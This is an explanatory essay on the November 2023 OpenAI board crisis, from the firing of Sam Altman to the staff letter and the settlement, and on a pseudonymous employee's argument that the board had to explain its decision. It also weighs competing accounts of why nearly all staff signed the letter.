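# Roon's public posts during the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

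## The firing, the staff revolt and roon's place in it

Roon is the pseudonym of a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts on X as @tszzl. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff then threatened to leave, and late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to his return. Employees carried on much of the dispute publicly on X, where roon was among those posting about the board and its powers.

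### How a nonprofit came to control a company

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. According to *OpenAI's alignment problem*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, they had also considered government funding and a venture-backed startup. They saw no feasible way to get the government to fund the project. A startup was feasible, but it would have put any superintelligence they built under the control of a single for-profit company. They chose a nonprofit instead and sought $1 billion to fund it.

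By 2019 they needed far more than that. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power, staff and AI supercomputers, and created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a limit, so OpenAI called the new company "capped-profit". The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of the whole organization. According to *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023), investors and employees both had to accept that OpenAI's Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

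OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, commits the organisation to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest, and the directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI's directors could therefore fire a successful chief executive, at great cost to investors, and still be doing their job as the Charter describes it. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation and left it in control of the for-profit business, as the board's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), explained in *Built to benefit everyone*.

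In early November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, who were independent and held no equity, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had left the board in March 2023, and Platformer wrote that the remaining group had arguably tilted away from corporate interests.

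### What the board announced, and what it left out

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's chronology, *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, puts the firing at 3:28 pm Eastern on the Friday, over a video call that did not include Brockman. The board had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, the night before. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, got one minute's warning.

The board gave its public reason for the firing in one sentence of the announcement that OpenAI (2023) posted that day. It said it had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered it in exercising its responsibilities. It gave no example, so outsiders could not tell what Altman had said or withheld, whether the subject was money, safety or something else, or how long it had gone on. The board also restated the mission and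 the Charter, but did not explain how a lack of candour had put either at risk.

Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman was to lose his position as board chair but keep his job at the company. He resigned in protest a few hours later.

Other people then tried to explain the firing, and their accounts did not match. Sutskever, defending the decision to employees at an all-hands meeting, called it "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which some of them took to mean that Altman had been pushing the technology too fast. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the cause was "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", not malfeasance or anything to do with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. On Sunday night the next interim chief executive wrote that the board had not acted over "any specific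 disagreement on safety". Platformer understandably judged that all this came close to exonerating Altman, since the statements kept ruling out explanations without supplying a reason. Fuller accounts of the board's motives came out only later.

### Hearts, then a slogan

Over the weekend of 18 and 19 November, investors and executives pressed the directors to resign and bring Altman back. They set the board two deadlines, at 5 pm Pacific on Saturday and again on Sunday, and both passed. Meanwhile, Altman posted "i love the openai team so much", and employees began replying with heart emojis. A writer for the newsletter Every, writing at the time, described a feed filled with them. One came from Murati, whom the board had just put in Altman's place, which made the hearts harder to read as simple affection.

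On Sunday Altman went to the office at the invitation of Murati and other executives, and posted a photograph of himself wearing a visitor's badge with the caption "First and last time i ever wear one of these". The press reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign, but that the talks were stuck on who would replace it and whether it had to issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. Bloomberg reported that Murati planned to rehire both Altman and Brockman.

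On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Sutskever told employees that Altman would not return. One person with knowledge of the situation told Efrati, for *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won't Return*, that dozens of employees had announced internally that they were quitting.

Many employees then began posting the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." MSPoweruser (2023) named several of them, including Murati, Lightcap, the chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, the vice-president of product Peter Welinder and the research scientist Hyung Won Chung. Murati's post is dated 20 November. Altman replied to such posts with hearts of his own, and the emoji became "something of a rallying cry" (Fortune, 2023). The slogan was more confrontational than the hearts. The board had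 legal control of OpenAI, and the staff were pointing out that this control would mean little if they left.

At 2:53 am Eastern on Monday 20 November, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, "together with colleagues". Microsoft said that any OpenAI employee could have a job. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any who joined his company instead. At 8:15 am Sutskever publicly reversed his position: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." Jan Leike, Sutskever's co-lead on OpenAI's work to control future superintelligent systems, said that the board should resign.

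### The staff letter

The open letter to the board came out the same morning. Its signers demanded that all the current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, had sat on OpenAI's board before.

Most of the letter is a complaint about the directors' conduct. The signers wrote that the leadership team had asked many times for specific facts behind the allegations and had never received any written evidence. They accused the board of negotiating in bad faith and of lacking the competence to oversee the company. They also wrote that the directors had told senior managers that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The signers presented this remark as damning, but it is less strange in light of the Charter, because the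 mission concerns what AGI does for humanity and not whether OpenAI survives. OpenAI even promises in the Charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to help it, if that project comes close to AGI first.

The threat was softer than most of the reporting on it. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, where they said every OpenAI employee was assured a position. Two sentences later they were firmer, writing "We will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. The threat was still conditional, and "may" left them room to stay, but the press usually reported it as a plain promise to leave. Reuters, in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023), cited a person familiar with the matter who said that about 500 employees, besides Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap, would resign.

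Twelve senior people headed the list of names. Murati came first. Sutskever came twelfth, and so put his name to a demand for his own resignation. The count rose quickly over the next day and a half:

- Early on Monday 20 November the reporter Kara Swisher put it at 505 of 700 employees, as VentureBeat relayed. Zvi gave the same 505 against a staff of 770, which makes it about two-thirds of the company instead of nearly three-quarters. He added that a later claim ran to about 650.
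- By Monday afternoon another reporter, Ashlee Vance, had it at 700. The South China Morning Post, in *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, reported more than 700 of roughly 770. Platformer's figure for mid-afternoon was higher still, at over 95 percent, which on a staff of 770 would take at least 732 signatures.
- Just before the settlement late on Tuesday 21 November it stood at 738 of 770, or 96 percent, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman makes triumphant return to OpenAI after days of chaos*.

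Monday's figures probably differ because reporters got them at different hours, as more employees were signing, and because estimates of how many people worked at OpenAI varied. By Tuesday, all but about thirty employees had signed. A company spokesperson confirmed that the board had received the letter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted an X post by one signer, the research scientist Noam Brown, who wrote that this was "not a civil war" and that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". Employees also had money at stake in a planned sale of shares.

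### The settlement

The two sides reached an agreement in principle late on Tuesday, as Confino (2023) reported in Fortune the next day. Altman would return as chief executive under a new initial board made up of Taylor as chair, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

The signers got most of what they had asked for. Altman and Brockman returned, and Taylor, one of the two people the signers had suggested as directors, joined the board. But the signers had demanded that every director leave, and D'Angelo stayed. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a seat on the board.

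The new arrangement formally began on 29 November, the day Toner announced her resignation. In messages to the company that afternoon, Altman and Taylor confirmed that Murati would return as chief technology officer, Sutskever would leave the board, and Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on it. Taylor promised an independent review of the events, and in December the board chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Taylor (2023) also wrote on X that he meant to step away once the transition was over. Altman told employees that OpenAI had not lost "a single employee". If that is right, the dozens who announced on Sunday night that they were quitting had all changed their minds, and nobody acted on the letter's threat.

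### Who roon is

Most of the employees in this story posted under their own names, and several were executives with a side in the negotiations. Roon's account is pseudonymous, but roon is known to work at OpenAI. Some months after the crisis, Zvi introduced roon as a "member of OpenAI's technical staff", and in the exchange Zvi was discussing, roon wrote as "someone at OpenAI". Connor Leahy, who was arguing against roon in that exchange, put the account's following at hundreds of thousands of people. Roon could see the mood inside the company firsthand but was not its spokesman. Roon recalled contacting the leadership when worried about a deployment, which suggests that roon did not have the power to decide such things. A post by roon is good evidence of what one employee was prepared to say in public, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI or its staff as a whole believed.

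No source shows roon posting the slogan or signing the letter. A signature would be hard to find, since an employee would presumably have signed under a legal name. Because 738 of 770 employees signed, any given employee very probably did, but that does not establish that roon did. The surviving record of roon's own words is thin. Zvi's *OpenAI: Altman Returns* reproduces one undated post, in which roon accepted that the board could intervene drastically but held that it had to explain itself. In the later exchange with Leahy, roon recalled having reminded people during the crisis that research on AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, was "vital" and that they should not throw it out along with everything else.

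## Roon's view: the board may fire the chief executive but must explain itself

The post that Zvi reproduced is four sentences long, and no other post by roon about the board seems to survive from that fortnight outside X. The post is undated, but it mentions staff moving elsewhere together, which became a real option on Monday 20 November, when Microsoft offered them all jobs. Zvi published it just after the new board took over on 29 November. Roon put the threatened move in the past tense, so a date late in that period seems more likely.

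Zvi's weekly round-ups from the same two weeks include two more roon posts, neither about the board. In the first, in *AI #39*, roon predicted that better and more creative reasoning would overcome language models' failure to make new discoveries. The second, in *AI #40*, is a thread about a future full of AI agents, in which human creativity is the bottleneck and people keep a share of AGI's profits and governance. Zvi asked why such a happy arrangement would last.

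### The argument

Roon's reasoning about the board runs roughly like this:

1. The board has a "red button", meaning that it can intervene drastically, in this case by firing the chief executive.
2. It "must explain why its decisions benefit humanity".
3. OpenAI already creates a great deal of value for humanity, so people should by default defend it "tooth and nail".
4. The directors offered no good reasons for firing Altman, and showed no respect either.
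5. That is why the staff could threaten to leave together. A board that fails to explain itself will face a revolt by employees, customers and partners.

Roon conceded a lot to the directors by accepting that they could fire the chief executive. He did not argue, as an employee angry about the firing might have, that a handful of people should never have had that power. The power was no secret. Less than two months earlier, Platformer's reporter had asked Toner on stage whether she would halt OpenAI's work on AGI if circumstances called for it, and she demurred. Zvi read roon as an ally on this point. He thought the board should keep its power to fire the chief executive but had to explain its use "if it wants that button to stick".

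The duty to explain is harder to define because roon did not say to whom the board owes the explanation. The Charter puts humanity first, but the people who can punish a silent board are the employees, customers and partners roon listed. All of them gain something from OpenAI carrying on as it is, so they could all reject an explanation that is excellent from humanity's point of view.

Roon was probably both predicting the staff revolt and defending it. The sentence about the revolt is a forecast, and someone who thought the staff were behaving badly could accept it. But roon's claim that OpenAI deserves defence by default is a moral one, and it puts the burden of proof on the directors. If people should defend OpenAI until someone gives them a good reason not to, and nobody gave one, then the staff were right to defend it. This defence is conditional, though, because on roon's terms a board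 that had good reasons and presented them decently ought to win.

Roon overstated the revolt when he wrote that the for-profit had been able to "unanimously move elsewhere". About thirty employees had not signed the staff letter at the last count, even Zvi's figure of 97 percent in *AI #39* is not unanimous, and nobody moved. Roon's argument still holds, since few companies could carry on after losing nearly all their staff. But signing a conditional threat is much easier than resigning, and nobody found out how many signers would have followed through.

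### Other accounts of what went wrong

The signers of the staff letter went further than roon. They thought the directors were unfit and demanded that all of them leave, with or without an explanation. But much of their evidence was that the directors would not give specifics, so their complaint overlaps with roon's. Some signers may well have held roon's milder view and signed the only document available.

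Others thought the directors had done their job. Skeet (2023), a specialist in leadership ethics writing in Fortune the week after the settlement, accepted that outsiders did not yet know how Altman had failed to be straightforward. But she pointed out that a nonprofit's board has a special duty to make sure the organisation meets its mission, and that directors who feel the chief executive is not fulfilling it "have cause to act". By that standard, the decision rests on the directors' own judgement, whether or not they can persuade the staff.

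Zvi endorsed a narrower argument by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, that the board was right to end "a false signal of supervision". If a chief executive makes it impossible for the board to supervise, Zvi wrote, the directors have a duty to bring things to a head even when nothing else is wrong. This is probably the best answer to roon, because the directors would have to show only that they could not rely on what Altman told them, not that OpenAI was harming anyone. The benefit to humanity would be that OpenAI's much-advertised oversight was real. In November 2023, however, the board asserted that it could not rely on Altman but did not show it.

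The philosopher Toby Ord thought the events had disproved the idea that anyone could hold Altman accountable, since "we now know the board *can't* fire him". The software developer Simon Willison thought much the same, saying that if a board fires Altman and he comes back four days later, "that's never going to work again". If they are right, there is no point in advising the board to explain itself better next time.

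Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed with Ord. He thought people had learned only that the staff had enough faith in Altman to defy the board "absent some good supporting arguments". He wrote that it was "untested" whether they would have given way to good arguments. He therefore thought people should lower their estimate of the board's power somewhat, but not by a huge amount.

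Zvi agreed with Bensinger, and in *AI #39* he imagined how the directors might have fired Altman. They would wait until employees had finished selling their shares, add credible new directors (he suggested Taylor, Summers, Shear and Murati) when they fired him, and make their case openly. He bet that this "goes considerably differently".

Bensinger's position is close to roon's but more cautious. Roon was sure that "even a modicum" of respect or good reasoning would have prevented the revolt, while Bensinger said only that nobody had tried. Zvi's imagined version doesn't show whether a different explanation alone would have prevented it either, because it also changes the board's membership and the timing.

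### "Consistent with the mission"

Roon favours OpenAI by default, which conflicts with the remark, reported in the staff letter, that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission. Zvi and others thought Toner had made the remark.

Zvi defended her. He complained that people had turned her remark into a claim that destroying OpenAI would accomplish its mission, when she was comparing two bad outcomes. He thought it highly reasonable to say that OpenAI ceasing to exist in its current form might be less bad for the mission than Altman having full control of the board and rushing ahead on every front without taking safety seriously enough, if those were the only options. His account of what she meant is partly guesswork, because the signers quoted only a few words of the conversation. But it fits the wording better than the hostile version, since an outcome can be consistent with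 a mission without achieving it.

The underlying disagreement is about what the mission is for. Roon valued OpenAI for the good it "currently creates", so in Roon's view anyone who would wreck it has to say what humanity gets in exchange. The opposing view is that the nonprofit exists to make sure AGI turns out well, and the company is one means to that end. A board that would never sacrifice the company could not supervise it properly, because everyone there would know the board would back down. OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stand aside for another project in some circumstances favours this second view.

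Still, the second view did not clearly support holding out in November 2023. By Monday 20 November, the most likely way for OpenAI to collapse was for most of its staff to join Altman at Microsoft, where they would do similar work with no Charter and no nonprofit board above them. A director who cared only about how AGI turns out would have had to count that against holding out.

*AI #39* reports that Bensinger asked how OpenAI's employees would behave in a dangerous future if they all think it crazy that shutting the company down could ever be consistent with its mission. Zvi observed there that Sutskever had come under pressure even though nobody had tried to turn off an existing system. Roon's default makes the problem worse because it requires the board to make a stronger case for intervening as OpenAI creates more value, and the most valuable AI systems may also be the most dangerous.

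### What the directors had, and why they kept quiet

Roon was right that the directors gave no good reasons in public. In a memo to staff, which commenters discussed in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, the four directors called the firing the only path to defending the mission, a claim that doesn't explain why it was necessary. Toner did little better when she resigned. In five posts on X (hlntnr, 2023), she wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work down. A reply saying she had "managed to say literally nothing" got 6,560 likes, compared with 7,065 for her first post.

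She was much more specific in May 2024, on the TED AI Show podcast. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* begins with her broadest claim, that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company, and in some cases "outright lied". One example she gave involved an academic paper she had co-written in October 2023 that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. After it came out, she said, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already "talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him".

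Fortune (2024) remarked that one could dismiss all this as sour grapes, but noted that Leike had just made damaging accusations of his own, writing that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint only partly supports hers, which was about honesty rather than priorities.

Toner's account changed the podcast host's mind. Zvi noted that the host had thought Toner was some kind of anti-technology crusader, and now understood that the dispute had been about governance and incentives. This modestly supports roon's belief in the value of explanations, though the host, unlike OpenAI's employees, had no job there at risk.

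By then WilmerHale had finished its review, and commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed its findings in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*. The findings were in one way close to roon's position. The review found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in firing Altman, although his conduct did not require it to. But it also found that the board had rushed, given key stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and never let Altman answer its concerns.

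In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that the review's findings were never put in writing and that the public got only an 800-word press release from OpenAI. He added that this shocked many people at the company. The new board was therefore not very forthcoming about why it was keeping Altman, yet no revolt followed, which is a problem for roon's forecast. Staff seem to demand an explanation mainly for decisions they dislike.

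In a deposition that became public in autumn 2025, Sutskever testified that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", as Zvi relayed from The Information. Zvi also quoted one reader's summary of the deposition, which says Sutskever plotted with Murati for over a year to remove Altman. The staff letter's signers had complained that they never received any written evidence, but some evidently existed and the directors did not share it.

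One reason for that seems to have been Murati. Discussing a Wall Street Journal article in *OpenAI #12*, Zvi wrote that much of the directors' information came from her and that they were counting on her support, which was partly why they felt unable to name her as their source. He concluded that if the article was accurate, any responsible board would have voted to remove Altman.

A rule that boards must explain themselves is hard to apply here, because the people who know most about a chief executive's misconduct usually work for the chief executive, and the board may have to keep quiet to protect them. During the crisis, Zvi had suggested another reason for silence, which was that the directors had no single damning incident to point to. They would have had to list many small ones, and people tend to judge such a list by its weakest item.

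But neither reason justifies as much silence as the directors kept. Zvi pointed out that protecting Murati does not explain why they could not be frank with her. According to him, even Shear, the chief executive they had chosen, could not get a full explanation and threatened to leave without one. A board that cannot publish its evidence can still show it in confidence to someone the staff trust. Roon's rule seems reasonable if doing so counts as explaining itself.

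Murati's and Sutskever's actions also cast doubt on roon's confidence that good reasons would have prevented the revolt. Both signed the staff letter, though they knew more of the case against Altman than almost anyone else at OpenAI, having supplied much of it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, attributes the board's failure to the directors' inability to persuade executives and employees. Yet these two hardly needed persuading that there was a problem. They may have decided by Monday that OpenAI's collapse would be worse than Altman's return, whatever he had done. If so, explanations mattered most in the first day or two, before the staff had sided with him.

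### Staff with money at stake

Roon treated the revolt as a sign that the board's reasons were bad. That inference holds only if better reasons would have made a revolt less likely. Many employees were waiting to sell shares, and some of them might have fought any firing that endangered the sale, however well the board explained it. A revolt by those employees is not evidence about the board's reasons. Zvi evidently thought money made some difference, since he had his imaginary board wait for the sale to finish. Nobody can say how much difference it made, because employees signed the same letter whether they acted out of loyalty, fear or self-interest.

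### Whether such power can last

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) examines the problem of letting people override investors for the sake of a mission. The paper calls such people "guardians", and its cautionary example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream subsidiary whose guardians could overrule investors. That experiment "ended in spectacular failure", because the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. According to the paper, Anthropic's investors face the same risk, so the company installed a "kill switch" that lets a super-majority of investors fire its guardians.

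OpenAI's investors had no such switch in 2023, but the directors still agreed to a new board within five days of firing Altman. The staff's threat to leave and Microsoft's offer to hire them had the same effect as a kill switch. Roon's post makes most sense as practical advice to guardians in that position. They can fire the chief executive, but they need to explain the decision convincingly because they cannot make anyone stay afterwards.

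The charge that guardians can achieve the opposite of what they intend also fits OpenAI fairly well. The directors had wanted to supervise Altman more effectively, but by March 2024 Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were off the board and Altman was back on it. Zvi had been more hopeful in November 2023. He predicted that if Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo ever decided to fire Altman again, which they have not tried to do, they would handle it very differently and get a very different result.

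## What outsiders concluded from employees' posts

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed the staff letter, and many also posted hearts or the slogan on X. Outsiders disagreed about why. Some thought the staff trusted Altman. Others thought they were protecting their money, giving in to pressure or trying to stop the company from collapsing. A few concluded that the staff no longer believed in the Charter.

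The number of signatures is weak evidence for any one of these reasons over the others, because nearly everyone might have signed for any of them. It helps more to look at who held out, what people wrote in their own words, and what they did after the crisis.

### Trust in Altman, or anger at the board

One outsider compared the staff to SpaceX engineers who love rockets and learn that the board has pushed out Elon Musk. In this hypothetical, Musk may be starting a rival company, the new chief executive resigns in protest, and a director who voted for the firing calls it a huge mistake. The outsider concluded that an engineer in that position wouldn't need a bribe or a threat to sign a letter asking for Musk back.

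A few hours before the settlement, Chelsea Voss, an engineer whom OpenAI hired in 2019 to work on alignment, posted one of the fuller statements of trust in Altman and Brockman. Voss wrote that they had earned that trust repeatedly over four years, and urged the board to consider what OpenAI had done for millions of people. The pseudonymous writer gwern includes the thread in a long reading list about Altman, under two sentences quoted from it: "I feel safe expressing myself to leadership. I love this place".

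Voss also mentioned that Geoffrey Irving had done the hiring. Irving had since left OpenAI and had criticised Altman on X the day before, so the thread looks like an answer to him. A reader asked Voss whether Irving was wrong or the two had had different experiences. Voss and Irving could easily both have been right, since a manager can treat one person well and another badly.

The thread is better evidence of trust than a post that only repeats the slogan, because it gives specific reasons. But Voss was writing where the whole company could see it, and a colleague who felt unsafe disagreeing would have been unlikely to say so on X.

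Some colleagues apparently did feel unsafe. In December 2023 the Washington Post reported that a few senior leaders had complained to the board about Altman that autumn. According to two people familiar with the board's thinking, the leaders described him as psychologically abusive and accused him of pitting employees against each other. The board also considered reports from several employees who said they feared retaliation. The Post's sources were anonymous and may well have wanted to justify the firing. If they were right, the near-unanimous letter hid serious distrust of Altman among people who worked closely with him. Time reported that such complaints had led the directors to expect more support from the executives, which was partly why they misjudged the reaction inside OpenAI.

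An employee could also have signed out of anger at the board, without trusting Altman much. A commenter who had worked in finance recalled that after layoffs on his team, the managers met everyone the same day and explained what had happened. Employees who see their board do less than that for a chief executive may wonder how it would treat them. Another commenter objected that a chief executive is not an ordinary employee, which is fair, since supervising the chief executive is a large part of a board's job. But even a flawed comparison could have frightened employees who had just watched the directors fire their boss without saying why.

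### Money

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs), its substitute for shares. In November 2023 employees were about to be able to sell some of them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times the $27–29 billion valuation in a sale earlier that year. Reporters wrote within days of the firing that the new sale was in jeopardy.

The units also gave employees a reason to copy each other. Each new signature made it more likely that the staff would leave together, and anyone who stayed would then hold units in an empty company. This is closer to a bank run than to a prisoner's dilemma, as some outsiders called it. In a bank run, people who would otherwise leave their money in the bank withdraw it because others are doing so.

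If money was the main motive, the employees with the most units should have pushed hardest. Senior employees probably held the most, and their names did come first on the letter. But they had also worked most closely with Altman, so this is weak evidence that money was the main motive. A breakdown of signers by holdings would be much more useful, but nobody has published one.

Altman's return saved the sale. OpenAI gave employees an extra month to decide whether to take part, and completed a deal in early 2024 that valued the company at $80 billion, according to the coverage gwern collected. The employees who signed therefore got most of what a purely selfish signer would have wanted, whatever their reasons for signing.

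Some of the people who left in 2024 cared less about money than this explanation suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that April, refused to sign an exit agreement although he expected to lose his vested equity as a result. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team working on how to control future superintelligent systems, turned down equity worth close to a million dollars on similar grounds. But these two were unusual, and Aschenbrenner had not signed the staff letter.

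### Pressure to sign

The near-unanimity of the employees' letter impressed the press but made some people suspicious. One commenter compared it to communist elections in which the Party got 99 percent of the vote, and to the Anticharter, a document that people in communist Czechoslovakia were afraid not to sign. If Altman returned, the few employees who hadn't signed could easily be listed as people who hadn't wanted him back.

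The best evidence of pressure to sign the letter comes from Aschenbrenner, who described it in a June 2024 podcast interview that Zvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the signers had not asked for an independent board to replace it. They had asked for two new "lead independent directors", so he presumably wanted a stronger guarantee about the other seats.

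OpenAI later fired him, officially for leaking information by sharing a planning document with outside researchers. He said that he had removed the confidential material first, and that the company told him it would have only warned him had he not also sent the board a memo about weak security. He also said that before firing him, OpenAI questioned him about his team's loyalty to the company and his actions during the board crisis. This is only his account, though more than a week later Zvi had seen no denial from OpenAI.

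Zvi concluded that if employees see a company freeze out those who don't sign, many will sign to protect themselves, so a figure like 95 percent doesn't show how many agreed with the letter. He is right about the figure, but Aschenbrenner was fired months after the letter, so fear of similar treatment could have influenced people in November 2023 only if they already expected retaliation. The complaints about retaliation in the Washington Post suggest that some did.

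On Monday 20 November, when about 700 employees had signed, only five of the ten people who wrote an OpenAI paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, were among them. One of the ten had left the company, so five of the remaining nine had signed, compared with about nine in ten employees across the company. If each of the nine had signed independently at the company's rate, a result that low would happen less than once in a hundred tries. But they were colleagues who may have influenced one another, and someone may have picked out this paper because it looked odd. Some of the missing four may also have signed later. At most, the count suggests that some research teams held back more than others, and that holding back was possible.

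### Fear that OpenAI would collapse

By Monday, even an employee who distrusted Altman could think that his return was the only way to save the company. OpenAI had the best models and a clear lead, but its president and several researchers had already resigned. Anyone who cared about that work had reason to sign the employees' letter. The desire to save the company explains Sutskever's signature better than trust in Altman does.

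It also fits an article by Hays and colleagues (2023) in gwern's list, which reported that OpenAI's employees "really, really did not want to go work for Microsoft". If that is right, most signers were threatening to do something they hoped to avoid, using Microsoft's offer to get OpenAI back as it was. But people who wanted to protect their units would also have wanted to avoid Microsoft, so neither the article nor the party at which employees reportedly celebrated Altman's return shows whether signers were motivated by fear of collapse or by money.

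If fear held the staff together, their unity should have weakened once OpenAI was safe, and it did. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, contrasted the "model of unity" of November 2023 with the company six months later, when Sutskever, Leike and the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger had just announced that they were leaving. Murati followed in September.

However, these people had new reasons to leave. OpenAI had promised the team that Sutskever and Leike led 20 percent of its computing power and had not delivered it. Kokotajlo said he had joined in the hope that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and that people started resigning when they realised it would not. The departures show that the unity did not last, but they are poor evidence that it was fake, because someone can sincerely support a chief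 executive in November and lose faith in him by May.

### A workforce that no longer believed in the Charter

Several outsiders were more critical. They pointed out that the board existed to put the mission ahead of money, and that nearly all the staff sided against it when it used its power. They thought it was worse that employees cited, as proof that the directors were fanatics, their remark that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission, even though the remark followed from the Charter. One commenter compared this to Americans hearing a candidate defend freedom of speech and calling it a dangerous new ideology.

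OpenAI's hiring could plausibly explain how this happened. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he personally approved every hire. OpenAI also offered very high pay, which attracts people who value it, and they are much more common than people who would put a charter first. Goldman noted that hundreds of employees had joined since ChatGPT launched at the end of 2022, often from product, sales and marketing, while earlier staff tended to come from AI research or safety.

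But employees could oppose this board and still support the Charter. Voss appealed to the "value for humanity" that OpenAI had created, which is close to roon's argument for defending the company by default. An employee who cared only about the mission could also have reasoned that if the researchers were all going to Microsoft, safety staff would do more good there than in what was left of OpenAI. Someone who had forgotten the Charter would have signed the same letter as someone who read it differently from the directors.

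Roon also gave evidence on the other side when he recalled having to remind people during the crisis that alignment research was vital. Zvi was not surprised, but called this "a scary thing for him to report having to do". Roon did not say whether these people were colleagues or strangers on X. If they were colleagues, some OpenAI staff had reacted to the firing by turning against safety research in general, which the company's Charter requires.

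In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman attributed the crisis to "interpersonal tensions that had built up" and said it was mostly not about technology. On his account, the staff were choosing between groups of people, and their choice is little evidence of what they thought of the Charter. Brockman was on the winning side, and it suits him to describe the crisis as a failure of management. Still, his account is a reason not to treat every heart emoji as an opinion on AI safety.

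### Who posts and who keeps quiet

Outsiders saw only the employees who chose to post. Those with doubts had little to gain by sharing them while their colleagues and Altman were replying to each other with hearts on X. Copying a slogan that is already circulating takes a few seconds, so outsiders could learn hardly more about employees' motives from a hundred copies than from ten.

Former employees had another reason to stay silent. Willison quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. It barred them for life from criticising the company or acknowledging that the restriction existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. The lack of criticism from former staff was therefore weak evidence that they approved of Altman. In May 2024, after Piper's reporting, OpenAI promised to change the policy.

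The following month, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Zvi found this telling, though he noted that the signers were a small share of OpenAI's staff. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought the fear was overdone. He replied that staff had always been free to worry about AGI in public, with lab leaders' support, as long as they didn't share confidential information. Zvi doubted that confidentiality was the only limit.

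Employees may speak more freely when they know their bosses agree. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI labs signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* said one benefit of the letter was that everyone at these companies would now know that favouring a slowdown was "executive-suite-approved". Senior executives' names came first on the 2023 staff letter, so it had that kind of approval from the start.

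### How people read roon

Roon has the same incentives as other employees but a far larger audience. Outsiders often used the account to gauge what people at OpenAI thought. In December 2023, one online commenter took staff members' strong feelings about calling roon @tszzl, never @roon, as a sign that the Washington Post's report had upset them.

In March 2024 Zvi called roon "one of the few candidates for a Worthy Opponent" on AI risk, because roon engaged with the arguments instead of denying that there was anything to discuss. Zvi was responding to a post in which roon said that AGI would still arrive if he, half his colleagues and Altman all died, and that if he felt no control over it, nobody else should.

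Tolga Bilge, who favours government intervention, took this as an OpenAI employee admitting that the company had basically no control over the speed of the technology. Leahy thanked roon for his honesty but called him a "grim warning" of what San Francisco does to people, comparing him to a walking corpse that serves a higher power. Roon replied that Leahy had misunderstood him. He meant that most people gain nothing by worrying about things they can't affect, and that Leahy, who could affect them, should carry on. His own rule was to "find your duty and do it without fretting about the outcome".

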